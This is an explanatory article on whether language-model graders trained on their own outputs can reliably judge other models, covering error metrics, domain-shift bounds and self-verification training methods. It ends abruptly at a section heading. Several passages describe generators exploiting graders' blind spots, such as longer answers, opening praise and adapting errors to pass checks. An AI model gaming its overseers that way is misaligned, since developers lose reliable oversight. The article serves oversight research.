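# Can a grader trained on its own outputs oversee other models?

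## What the question means and how a grader is measured

A grader is a language model that judges outputs. It may mark an answer right or wrong, score it, or flag an action as harmful. Developers use graders because models produce far more text than people can read, and some already let a model judge its own outputs during production training. Suppose a company has its model write solutions to several thousand maths problems with known answers. It then asks the same model which solutions are correct, and rewards it whenever its verdict agrees with the answer key. After enough rounds, the model judges its own solutions well. The company then asks it to judge solutions from another company's model to problems with no answer key. How far the company should trust these verdicts depends on whether the model learned to recognise mathematical mistakes in general or only the kinds it tends to make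 itself.

The case for trying rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues stated this in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), but they were writing about human evaluators, whose feedback would train a model to assign rewards. If the assumption also holds for models, a grader could usefully check work that it could not have done itself.

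Graders have different names for different jobs. A verifier judges whether an answer is correct. A reward model gives a score that developers use to train another model or to choose among its outputs. A critic also explains what is wrong, or scores an AI agent's whole run. A monitor checks a model's actions or internal state for misbehaviour, sometimes using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The generator is the person or model that wrote the output being graded.

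Outputs are on-policy for a model if that model produced them, and off-policy if they came from another model, a person or a script. The maths grader above generated its own training data, so all of its training examples were on-policy. Other graders are trained on off-policy examples, and many are chat models prompted to judge without any training as graders. Much of the evidence on how error rates vary between generators comes from these prompted graders. It is good evidence that the problem exists, but it cannot show whether training on self-generated data makes the problem better or worse.

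Transfer means how much of a grader's measured skill remains when the generator changes. The new generator may be a person, a model from the same model family (models that share a developer's base model or training line), or a model from a different family. It may also be a model trained to score well with this grader, which is a harder case because the outputs then change in response to the grader's weaknesses.

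### The measures

A verifier can pass a wrong answer or reject a right one, and a single accuracy figure hides which of these it does. The false acceptance rate, written f here, is the share of wrong outputs that the grader passes:

f = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

Many papers call f, the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, the false positive rate. The share of correct outputs that it accepts is a. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the medical terms sensitivity for a and specificity for 1 − f. The two error rates, f and 1 − a, can be quite unequal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of graders used in training, cites a model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

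Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are in fact correct. If the generator is right with probability p, then

precision = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)

This is the figure that matters to someone who acts on the grader's approval. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) bases its measure of "verifier gain" on this figure, which it says is also the expected accuracy of a system that keeps sampling answers until the verifier accepts one. The formula is easier to reason with in odds form, where an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/f. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds, while one that accepts 90% of both leaves them unchanged.

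Many graders give a score instead of a verdict. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that such a grader scores a random good output above a random bad one:

AUROC = P(score of a good output > score of a bad output), with ties counted as half

An AUROC of 0.5 means the grader is guessing, and 1 means it ranks answers perfectly. AUROC does not involve a cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing graders but risky to rely on when deploying them. If a new generator's fluent prose raises the scores of its good and bad answers by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more bad answers pass a cut-off that the developer set using the old generator.

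Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed rate of being right. When a calibrated grader is 80% sure, it is right 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, for which one sorts the judgements into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of judgements in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|

### Why a figure for one generator may not hold for the next

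A new generator can differ from the old one in how often it is wrong, what kinds of mistakes it makes, and how it writes. These differences usually occur together, but they cause different problems and need different remedies.

A change in the share of wrong outputs is the mildest. Take a grader with a = 90% and f = 20%. On a generator that is right 70% of the time its precision is 91%. On one that is right 40% of the time, precision drops to 75%, though the grader makes errors of each type exactly as often as before. AUROC stays put too. Calibration can suffer, since a confidence that suited the stronger generator is now too high. Lee and colleagues show that a known formula undoes this kind of shift when the aim is to estimate a generator's accuracy:

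share correct = (share accepted − f) / (a − f)

In the example, the grader accepts 48% of the weaker generator's answers, and (0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) recovers the true 40%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the estimate stayed unbiased as the labelled sample's accuracy ranged from 25% to 75% while the test set's stayed at 50%. The method requires a and f to be the same for both sets of answers. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and name response length and style among the things that might influence a judge.

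The assumption fails most plainly when the kinds of mistake change. Suppose the maths grader accepts 90% of correct answers, 10% of answers with an arithmetic slip, and 60% of answers that reason soundly from a false premise. Both generators, the grader itself and the other company's model, are right 70% of the time. Of the grader's own errors, 80% are slips and 20% are false premises. The other model has the reverse mix. The false acceptance rate is then an average over kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is:

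own errors: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%

other model's errors: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%

| | Grader's own answers | Other model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 70% |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 50% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 69% | 78% |
| Precision | 91% | 81% |

The grader is the same and the two generators are equally good, but 19% of the answers it approves are now wrong, up from 9%. Ranking the models by acceptance rate would put the other model nine points ahead. Correcting for the grader's error rates makes the estimate worse if those rates were measured on its own answers. The corrected estimate is (0.78 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 83%, compared with a raw acceptance rate of 78% and a true accuracy of 70%.

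Real graders behave this way. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) prompted Mistral Large to judge the reasoning of two small open models on exam questions, with the final answer letter removed. In engineering, the two models' true accuracies differed by about one percentage point, but Mistral Large accepted 36% of the wrong answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B and only 20% of those from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw acceptance rates put Gemma 9 points ahead, and a correction using Qwen's error rates put it 21 points ahead. In biology, Gemma was truly better by 4.8 points, but the raw comparison put it 13 points behind and the same kind of correction put it 33 points behind, mainly because the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers and only 75% of Gemma's. A check for transfer therefore has to measure *a* as well as *f*.

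Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, give the broadest picture of how f varies. They had 15 models each judge answers from all 15, by prompting alone, on maths, knowledge and reasoning questions. To make the comparison fair, they measured error detection only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. In maths, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false acceptance rate, f, was therefore 32% for the weak model and 83% for the strong one. Even if it accepted every correct answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer was correct by about 3 for the weak model and by only 1.2 for the strong one.

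Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the verifier, so that pair alone cannot show whether the generator's strength or the shared origin is responsible. But the decline appears with nearly all the verifiers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models contradict themselves or make other visible slips, while strong models tend to miss a case early on and then argue consistently from that mistake, producing a tidy solution with a wrong answer. A separate model that searched the solutions for surface-level errors found fewer as the generators got stronger. The slips and false premises in the worked example are a simplified version of this.

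Doctors have known about this problem for decades. They call it the spectrum effect, meaning that a test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the mix of patients as well as on the test. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates it with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Researchers try the test on infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and on controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and find that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population, where borderline cases are common, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%. If one in ten of a family doctor's patients with such symptoms has the infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time at the clinics' rates, but only 50% of the time at the general population's rates. A doctor who adjusts for how rare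 the infection is but keeps the clinics' error rates will therefore overestimate how often a positive result is right. A developer who adjusts for another model's accuracy but keeps the grader's old error rates makes the same kind of mistake.

Style is harder to isolate, because a model that writes differently usually makes different errors too. Translation comes close, since it changes the wording but keeps most of the content. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a small reward model, trained on English summaries, on choosing the better of two summaries of a text. Its accuracy was 72.3% in English, 70.3% when only the source texts were translated into French, Spanish or German, and 65.7% when only the summaries were translated. Translating the summaries also raised the calibration error from 14.5%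 to 20.0%. Machine translation may have made some summaries worse, and the reward model is very small by current standards. Still, changing the responses caused the larger loss, and switching generators also changes the responses, even when the questions stay the same. *Checking the Checkers* likewise reports that graders of step-by-step reasoning can reward surface form over valid logic.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) separates a shift in response style from a shift in the share of correct answers, and lists both as needing more theory and more experiments. A high false acceptance rate on a new model may mean that the grader is lenient with every model or that this model's errors are unusually easy to miss. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, separates these explanations by having every grader judge every model's wrong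 answers with the model's identity hidden. It then uses a statistical model to estimate each grader's general leniency separately from how easy each model's errors are to miss. Without this full set of pairings, a comparison of two graders on two models can easily mistake one effect for the other.

### A limit on how much can be lost

Learning theory has a general result about classifiers that move from one source of data to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any classifier h from a given class,

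error of h on the new source ≤ error of h on the old source + ½d + λ

plus a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow. Error here means every wrong verdict, false rejections included.

The old-source error is how often the grader misjudges its own answers, which the developer already knows. The distance d measures how much the two generators' outputs differ in ways that could matter to a grader of this class, so a difference in style that affects no grader's verdict adds nothing. Any two graders in the class disagree with each other at some rate on each source, and half of d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two sources that any single grader in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no grader in the class handles both generators well, and training on one generator cannot be expected to produce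 a good grader for the other.

The maths example illustrates the bound. The grader is wrong on 13% of its own answers, with 7 points from rejecting right answers and 6 from accepting wrong ones. Slips make up 24% of its own outputs and 6% of the other model's, while false premises make up 6% and 24%. If each kind of answer looks the same whichever model wrote it, the rate at which any two graders disagree can differ by at most 18 points between the two models' outputs. If some grader in the class could also judge both models perfectly, λ is zero and the bound is 13 + 18 = 31%. The grader's actual error on the other model is 22%.

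A developer can estimate the distance without knowing which answers are correct by training a classifier to identify the source of each output. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimated distance. Ben-David and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on reviews of several kinds of product and testing them on clothing reviews. Error was higher when the training products were more distant from clothing, but the bound was too loose to be useful. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well over one half, so the bound allowed more error than random guessing would produce. The estimate also tends to be lower than the distance the theorem requires, so a small value is encouraging but doesn't prove that the true distance is small. Measuring λ requires correct labels for some of the new generator's outputs, which a developer hoping to transfer a grader without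 new labels doesn't have.

The theorem also assumes that both sources are fixed, but a generator trained against the grader changes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, treats the chance of false acceptance as a property of each particular error, and points out that the errors that survive a check are the ones best suited to passing it. In the worked example, even before any training, false premises make up 20% of the grader's own errors but 60% of the errors it accepts. Training that rewards acceptance will reinforce whatever errors the grader accepts. The same problem may arise without training. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances once the generator adapts to its feedback.

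If the other model stayed right 70% of the time but all its errors became false premises, precision would fall from 81% to 78%. If all its errors were of a kind that the grader always accepts, precision would be 68%, slightly below the 70% that users would get by ignoring the grader and accepting every answer.

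## How a model is trained to grade its own outputs

The company in the maths example had an answer key. Every way of training a grader needs an answer key or some substitute, because a model that overlooks an error while solving a problem may well overlook it again while checking. Rewarding its unaided opinion would then reinforce the mistake. The main choice is where to get the label that marks a judgement as right or wrong. It can come from known answers, from pairs of responses in which one is deliberately made worse, from a copy of the model that has seen the solution, or from the model's own verdicts. The source of the label determines which errors training can correct, and so how useful the grader is when another model makes them.

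### Known answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, give a complete recipe for maths. They used three small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems.
2. A simple program compares each final answer with the key and labels the solution right or wrong.
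3. The program throws out malformed and overlong solutions, and drops any problem on which all the solutions are wrong.
4. From what remains it picks 128 solutions, spread over different problems, half of them right and half wrong. Without this balance, a model that solves most problems could earn nearly full reward by accepting everything.
5. The model reads each problem with its solution and gives eight separate verdicts. A verdict that matches the label earns a reward.

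The reward then changes the model through group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each verdict with the others on the same solution:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

If six of the eight verdicts are right, each right one has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training makes the right verdict more likely and the wrong one less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example, even though the correct label was available. All eight are wrong in fewer than 2% of groups for a kind of error that the model accepts 60% of the time, but in 92% of groups for one that it accepts 99% of the time. Training with an answer key therefore corrects errors that the model sometimes notices but has little effect on those it almost never notices.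 Dropping the problems that the model always gets wrong further narrows what it practices on.

A model needs separate practice at judging. When Chen and colleagues trained the 1.5B model only to solve problems, it barely got better at checking its own solutions. Training only on checking improved checking and, more surprisingly, solving. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 7B model solved 38.4% of problems after learning only to check and 38.9% after learning only to solve, and the version that learned to check wrote solutions about a quarter as long. Adding the trained 1.5B model's checks to a majority vote among its answers raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4%. Checks from before training raised it by 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on another benchmark by 3.6 points. The trained models also got better at checking solutions from another model, though that model was also built on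 Qwen.

The label covers only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right number through a bad argument counts as right, so the grader is rewarded for approving it. A correct rejection also gets the same reward whether or not the grader identified the actual flaw.

### Pairs in which one response is worse by design

Many requests have no single right answer, but a trainer can still label a pair of responses by making one worse on purpose. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta used this idea in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) to train Llama-3-70B-Instruct to choose the better of two responses. They selected 20,582 requests that people had written to a chatbot and had Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, answer each one. For each request, Mixtral then wrote a similar-looking one with a different meaning, and a good answer to it. This second answer is fluent but doesn't answer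 the original request, so nobody has to compare the two responses to label it as the worse one.

For each pair, the researchers sampled 15 judgements with written reasons, kept one that picked the better response, and discarded the pair if none did. They fine-tuned the original Llama model on the kept judgements and used the new model to write the next set, for five rounds in all. As with the answer key, the grader learns nothing from a pair it gets wrong all 15 times. A better grader should get more pairs right at least once, so Wang and colleagues expected the training set to grow over the rounds.

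The grader was tested on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs with known winners. The last column of the table shows the same Llama model after training on about 10,000 human ratings.

| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Before training | After round 1 | After round 5 | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.6 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 58.9 | 69.0 | 84.2 | 70.0 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 88.8 |
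| Reasoning | 78.5 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 86.7 |
| Overall | 75.4 | 83.9 | 88.3 | 85.6 |

Two thirds of the overall rise from 75.4 to 88.3, which is often taken as a success for self-training, came in the first round, when Mixtral wrote both the responses and the judgements. Llama wrote the judgements only in later rounds and never wrote the responses. The grader learned partly from its own judgements, but because the responses came from another model, it did not train on self-generated data as defined here.

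The test responses were not Llama 3's own either, because it came out a month after the benchmark, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which took most of them from existing collections. The chat pairs include responses from GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B, Llama 2 Chat 70B and Guanaco 13B, and Tulu 2 70B and OpenAI's older Davinci003. The maths pairs match human reference answers with a model's faulty solutions, and the coding pairs match correct programs with buggy ones. The score of 88.3 measures how well the grader judges responses from other models and people. That is encouraging for oversight, but several of those models are older Llama models or derived from them. Wang and colleagues also give no matching score for Llama 3's own responses, so the result cannot show how much of its skill the grader keeps when it judges other models' responses instead of its own.

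The gain also depends heavily on the test. On MT-Bench, a set of chat responses with human preferences, agreement with people rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. On RewardBench, the largest rise was in Chat Hard. In about half of its pairs (226 of 456), the worse response comes from a similar but different prompt, much like the training pairs. This resemblance probably helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because training on pairs made the same way from coding requests left Chat Hard slightly lower, at 55.9. In Reasoning, where the worse response contains a bug or a mathematical mistake, the five rounds gained just 2.5 points. When the researchers instead trained on right and wrong answers to school maths problems, Reasoning rose to 83.0 and Chat Hard did not change.

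### A copy that has seen the solution

A reference solution contains much more information than the single bit in a right-or-wrong label. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this additional information. Wu and Raghunathan observe that a model often cannot find the flaw in a solution unaided but can find it when given a correct solution for comparison. Their verifier also acts as a critic by explaining its verdicts. In a loop of up to 20 rounds, a generator writes a solution, the verifier accepts it or rejects it with feedback, and the generator revises it if it was rejected.

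To train the verifier, Wu and Raghunathan run the same model under two prompts. One copy sees the problem x and the attempted solution y. The informed copy also sees the reference solution y*. Training brings the first copy's feedback closer to the second's by reducing

L_match = average over (x, y) of D( V(· | x, y) ‖ V*(· | x, y, y*) )

V is the unaided verifier's probability distribution over everything that it might write, V* is the informed copy's, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. In practice, the unaided verifier writes its own feedback, and at each word training pulls its probabilities towards those of the informed copy given the same text so far. The full loss adds the reward for correct verdicts from the known-answer recipe:

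L = L_match + λ · L_verdict

where λ sets the weight of that reward. At test time, the verifier works without the reference solution.

This removes one weakness of the answer key. If the unaided verifier accepts a flawed solution every time, comparing its verdicts with one another provides no training signal. The informed copy's output still differs from the verifier's word by word, which provides a signal, if the copy can detect the flaw when given the correct solution.

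In the main experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B served as both generator and verifier on two sets of maths problems. It had solved the "Hard" problems in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts and the "Hardest" problems in none. With the trained verifier, the loop ended at 27.4% on Hard, up from 20.6% with an untrained one, and at 5.5% on Hardest. The much larger Qwen3-32B scored 17.8% and 2.7% without a verifier. The gains were larger on science questions, where training the verifier raised Qwen3-8B's score from 11.4% to 42.4% on Hard and from 2.1% to 21.0% on Hardest.

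Three simpler ways of training the verifier achieved little:

- Rewarding correct verdicts alone, which is the known-answer recipe, helped only marginally.
- Adding a reward from a second model, GPT-5.2, that graded the feedback had little effect.
- Ordinary fine-tuning on feedback written by the informed copy brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because the verifier practised on the informed copy's text but had to continue its own at test time, and soon reached situations that it had never met in training.

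The first comparison is the most informative because it uses the same answers and problems. It suggests that knowing where a solution goes wrong is much more useful than knowing only that it is wrong. It does not show that an answer key produces poor verdicts, because the loop also rewards useful feedback.

When Wu and Raghunathan compared verifiers at the same share of accepted solutions, the trained one's precision was three to five times higher. This counts against the explanation that it helps on problems this difficult just by rejecting more, which gives the generator more attempts. To measure the feedback separately, they replaced the verdicts with correct ones. Compared with a bare notice that the answer seemed wrong, the untrained model's feedback added 5.2 points on Hard, and trained feedback added another 3.2.

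Their examples show both what the verifier learned and where it still fails. One problem defines a sequence that starts with the numbers 1 to 2,020, after which every term is the average of the previous 2,020. The generator assumed the limit was the average of the starting numbers, about 1,010, but the correct limit is 1,347. The untrained verifier accepted this answer, while the trained one rejected it and identified the false assumption. In a problem about a slow watch, the trained verifier was right to reject the answer, but its explanation called an elapsed time of 140 hours incorrect and then gave 140 hours as the correct figure. An informed copy can reject a solution only because it differs from the reference, and a verifier that imitates it may learn to reject solutions without learning to identify what is wrong with them.

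Smaller models benefited from the same training. With a 4B verifier checking the 8B generator, the loop reached 26.4% on Hard, close to the 27.4% with the 8B verifier. With a 1.7B verifier it reached 21.7%, about level with the 20.6% from the untrained 8B verifier. Here a weaker model usefully checks a stronger one, as oversight requires. But the method trains each verifier on solutions from the generator it will check, so the small verifiers learned from the 8B model's outputs and not their own. Every model in these experiments also belongs to the Qwen3 family, so the results don't show whether a verifier trained on one model's solutions could check a model from another family.

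Wu and Raghunathan also used the verifier to train the generator. They took a version of Qwen3-8B that ordinary reinforcement learning no longer improved and continued its training inside the loop, with the verifier frozen. Its first-attempt accuracy on Hard problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, without a verifier at test time, while the same number of extra steps of ordinary training produced no improvement. Most of this benefit did not depend on a trained verifier. Averaged over both sets of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the generator checked its own work, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier. After 20 rounds of revision, the gap was wider, at 39.4% versus 43.3%. In all these runs the generator was rewarded only for a correct final answer, so a mistaken verifier could waste its attempts but could not cause it to be rewarded for a wrong answer.

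### The model's own verdicts

That protection disappears when the model's own verdict is the label. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tried this with Llama 2 70B. The researchers first trained the model with some human guidance, using 3,200 good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as people had. After that, the model supplied its own labels. It wrote four answers to each new request and scored each answer out of five, three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a training pair. The researchers then applied direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other, and repeated the process with the new model.

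To test the grader, they measured how often it ordered two human-written responses as people had.

| Stage of training | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|
| Good answers only | 65.1% |
| Plus grading examples based on human rankings | 78.7% |
| Plus one self-labelled round | 80.4% |
| Plus a second self-labelled round | 81.7% |

The human rankings added 13.6 points and the two self-labelled rounds added 3.0. Those rounds trained the model only to answer, so any gain in judging was a side effect. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to better general instruction-following. The win rate of the model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. But the answers' average length more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552, and judges are known to favour long answers. The model improved little in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that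 the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

A simplified version of the method shows why. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the log of the probability that the model already gives it:

reward(y) = log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the model's probability of answering y to request x. Suppose each round of training adds the difference in reward between two answers to the log of the odds between them. The odds are then squared every round. A wrong answer that starts at 60%, against 40% for the right one, goes to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Had the right answer started at 60%, it would have gained in the same way. The process makes the model more certain of whatever it already preferred. A model that scores answers in words does not simply read off its own probabilities, so its errors need not grow like this, but nothing in the procedure corrects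 them either.

Later work tries to improve the judge as well. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the concern that if the answers improve and the judge does not, the feedback stops being informative and the model learns to exploit the judge's flaws. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the same model therefore also grades its own judgements, and training favours the better ones. The judge's agreement with people rose from 57.7% to 66.6% in the second round, then fell to 63.0% by the fourth. With ordinary self-rewarding, agreement also peaked in the second round, at 64.1%, and ended at 61.5%. The judge may have adapted to the model's own answers while the test contained human ones, or it may simply have got worse. These figures don't show which, but they show that the steady rise over Yuan and colleagues' two self-labelled rounds need not continue.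 *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in maths by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines an answer key with the model's own judgments to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about sound recordings. The model writes eight chains of reasoning for each question, and a frozen copy of the model, the critic, compares them in pairs. Each chain earns one point for a win and half a point for a tie, averaged over its seven opponents, on top of the reward for a correct final answer. Every 200 steps, the current model replaces the critic unless the current model's accuracy has dropped. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, this method reached 76.1%, compared with 75.1% with a frozen outside judge and 74.6% with the answer key alone. These are small differences from single training runs, and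 1.5 points is only 15 questions. Replacing the critic every 50 steps removed the whole gain. Fan and colleagues warn that an unreliable critic would carry its errors forward at each replacement. In a small check of the critic's reliability, three people examined four cases and agreed with it on all of them.

### Use in production models

Two Chinese developers have built self-judging into the training of large released models. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes how one of them trains on tasks that a program cannot check. Developers usually train a separate reward model for these tasks on many human preferences. DeepSeek dropped the reward model and has the model in training evaluate outputs as well, guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria). Reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. DeepSeek reports that this gives very robust scores and needs only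 a small, varied set of human annotations, but it gives no figures for judging accuracy, either on the model's own outputs or on other models'.

The benchmarks in *DeepSeek-V4* measure the finished model, so they cannot show how well it grades its own outputs. DeepSeek first trained specialists in areas such as maths, coding and agent tasks, and then trained a single model to match more than ten of them. Much of the reward came from tasks with checkable answers, so the model could have become very capable even if its judgement on open-ended tasks were mediocre.

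Moonshot trains Kimi K2 using both the model's own verdicts and known answers. According to Moonshot's announcement, K2 acts as its own critic on tasks such as writing a research report. Moonshot first used public and in-house preference data to teach K2 to judge. K2 then writes several responses to a request and compares them in pairs against rubrics for qualities such as clarity, fluent conversation and objectivity. Other rubrics forbid opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good, since a model could learn to do these things to get better verdicts from the critic.

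Throughout this training, Moonshot keeps updating the critic on K2's latest attempts at problems with checkable answers. The aim is for the critic to keep pace with the model and to apply what it learns from maths and code to subjective tasks. Moonshot publishes no measurement of the critic's accuracy that would test whether this transfer works. Training on algebra problems with known answers can keep the critic accurate on algebra while its judgement of essays becomes less reliable. The rubrics also discourage hedging and favour a single clear answer, with the known side effect that the critic may prefer a confident response where a cautious one would be more accurate.

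### What each kind of label can teach

The maths grader from the earlier example catches most arithmetic slips, its own usual error, but accepts 60% of false premises, the other model's usual error. Suppose the company has no answer key and labels each of the grader's solutions with the grader's own majority verdict. Right answers and slips get the correct labels, but false premises get the label "right" because the grader accepts them more often than not. If training makes the grader fully consistent with these labels, it will accept every right answer and every false premise, and reject every slip.

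| | Own answers, before | Own answers, after | Other model's answers, before | Other model's answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| All wrong verdicts | 13% | 6% | 22% | 24% |
| Precision | 91% | 92% | 81% | 74% |

A company that tested the grader only on the grader's own answers would see its grading mistakes fall by half. But the grader has become worse at grading the other model's answers, because it learned to accept the errors that model makes most. Training on its own verdicts could make the grader more consistent, but could not teach it that false premises are errors.

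An answer key would show which of the grader's verdicts were right. The grader rejects 40% of false premises, so almost every group of eight verdicts on a false premise would include some correct ones for training to reinforce. The key would help little with a kind of error that the grader almost never rejects, and it would reward the wrong verdict whenever a false premise happened to lead to the right number. It also requires problems with checkable answers, which much of the work people want models to oversee lacks.

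Constructed pairs can cover that kind of work, but only for defects that someone thinks to build in. The maths grader would not learn much about false premises from pairs in which one response answers the wrong question. For that, the company would first have to know that the grader had this weakness, and then make solutions that argue well from false premises.

A copy of the model given the reference solution could identify the specific false premise, even in a solution that the unaided grader always accepts. This approach needs a reference for each training problem, and the model must be able to recognise the flaw when it compares the solution with the reference. If it can't, the grader has no better judgement to learn from. The copy may also mislead the grader about a sound solution that uses a different method from the reference.

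## What the grader learns from grading itself

A grader that has practised on its own answers may have learned several different things, and its accuracy on those answers does not show which. Suppose the maths grader from the earlier example rejects one of its own geometry solutions, and the solution is indeed wrong. Any of four kinds of knowledge could lie behind the verdict:

- The grader knows what the right answer is. The solution gives an area of 12, and the grader can tell that the area is 14.
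- It knows how wrong answers tend to be phrased. The solution hedges or changes course halfway, as wrong solutions often do.
- It knows which questions this generator gets wrong. The model has failed most geometry problems before, so the grader would doubt any answer to this one.
- It has private knowledge of its own state. Something inside the model registers uncertainty about the problem, and no outsider could recover this from the text or from past results.

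Knowledge of the right answer should transfer fully, because the area is 14 no matter who wrote the solution. Knowledge of phrasing should transfer only to the extent that the new generator's mistakes read like the old one's. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models write tidy wrong solutions, which suggests that knowledge of phrasing will become less useful as generators improve. Knowing which questions one model gets wrong helps with grading another if both fail the same ones. Private knowledge should transfer worst, because the grader's own uncertainty is weak evidence about another model, which may have had good reason to be sure of the answer.

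A grader that relied heavily on private knowledge of itself would judge itself well and other models badly. If such knowledge contributes little, a model has no advantage as its own judge, and a developer can choose the most knowledgeable grader.

### Two models grade themselves and each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They collected ten models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The models explained their answers in free text, and a judge model with the answer key marked each answer right or wrong. A model's questions, answers and marks make up its record.

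The researchers trained each grader, a language model, on about 10,000 examples from a record. Each example gave the generator's name, the question and the answer, and the grader learned to reply "yes" if the answer was right and "no" if it was wrong. The probability of "yes" served as its confidence. These graders reply without reasoning first, so they cannot work through a long solution as Wu and Raghunathan's verifiers do.

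For the main comparison, Xiao and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama3-70B. They trained each model once on its own record and once on the other's, and tested it on new answers from the model whose record it had learned. They then repeated the experiment with the answers hidden, so the grader had to predict from the question alone whether the generator would answer correctly.

| Grader | Generator | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only |
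|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 84.6% | 0.838 | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Llama | Qwen | 84.4% | 0.784 | 82.8% | 0.732 |
| Qwen | Llama | 84.4% | 0.875 | 78.2% | 0.753 |
| Llama | Llama | 80.7% | 0.788 | 77.6% | 0.747 |

When the graders could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge: it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, against Llama's 78.3%. They hid the answers to remove that advantage, and the two graders' accuracies then came within a point of each other. But these accuracies carry almost no information, because a grader that always said "yes" would score about 83.5% on Qwen and 78.3% on Llama.

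AUROC is more useful here. Comparing the average of the two self-graded rows with the average of the two swapped rows cancels out any general difference between the graders or between the generators. Self-grading scores slightly higher when the grader sees only the question (0.755 to 0.743), but lower when it also sees the answer (0.813 to 0.830). If the graders had private knowledge to draw on, it should have helped self-grading in both conditions.

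Other pairs of models gave similar results. Gemma 3 4B judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, while the larger Gemma 3 27B, trained on the same record, reached 83.1%. Qwen3-8B, trained on Llama3-70B's record, achieved an AUROC of 0.803 on Llama's answers, compared with 0.788 for Llama itself. This is encouraging for oversight because Qwen3-8B is much smaller than Llama3-70B and comes from a different family. Xiao and colleagues also compared five models that had not been trained as graders. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, but it judged its own answers less well than those of the other models.

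None of these swaps tests transfer, however. Every trained grader had learned from the record of the generator that it went on to judge.

### Taking information away

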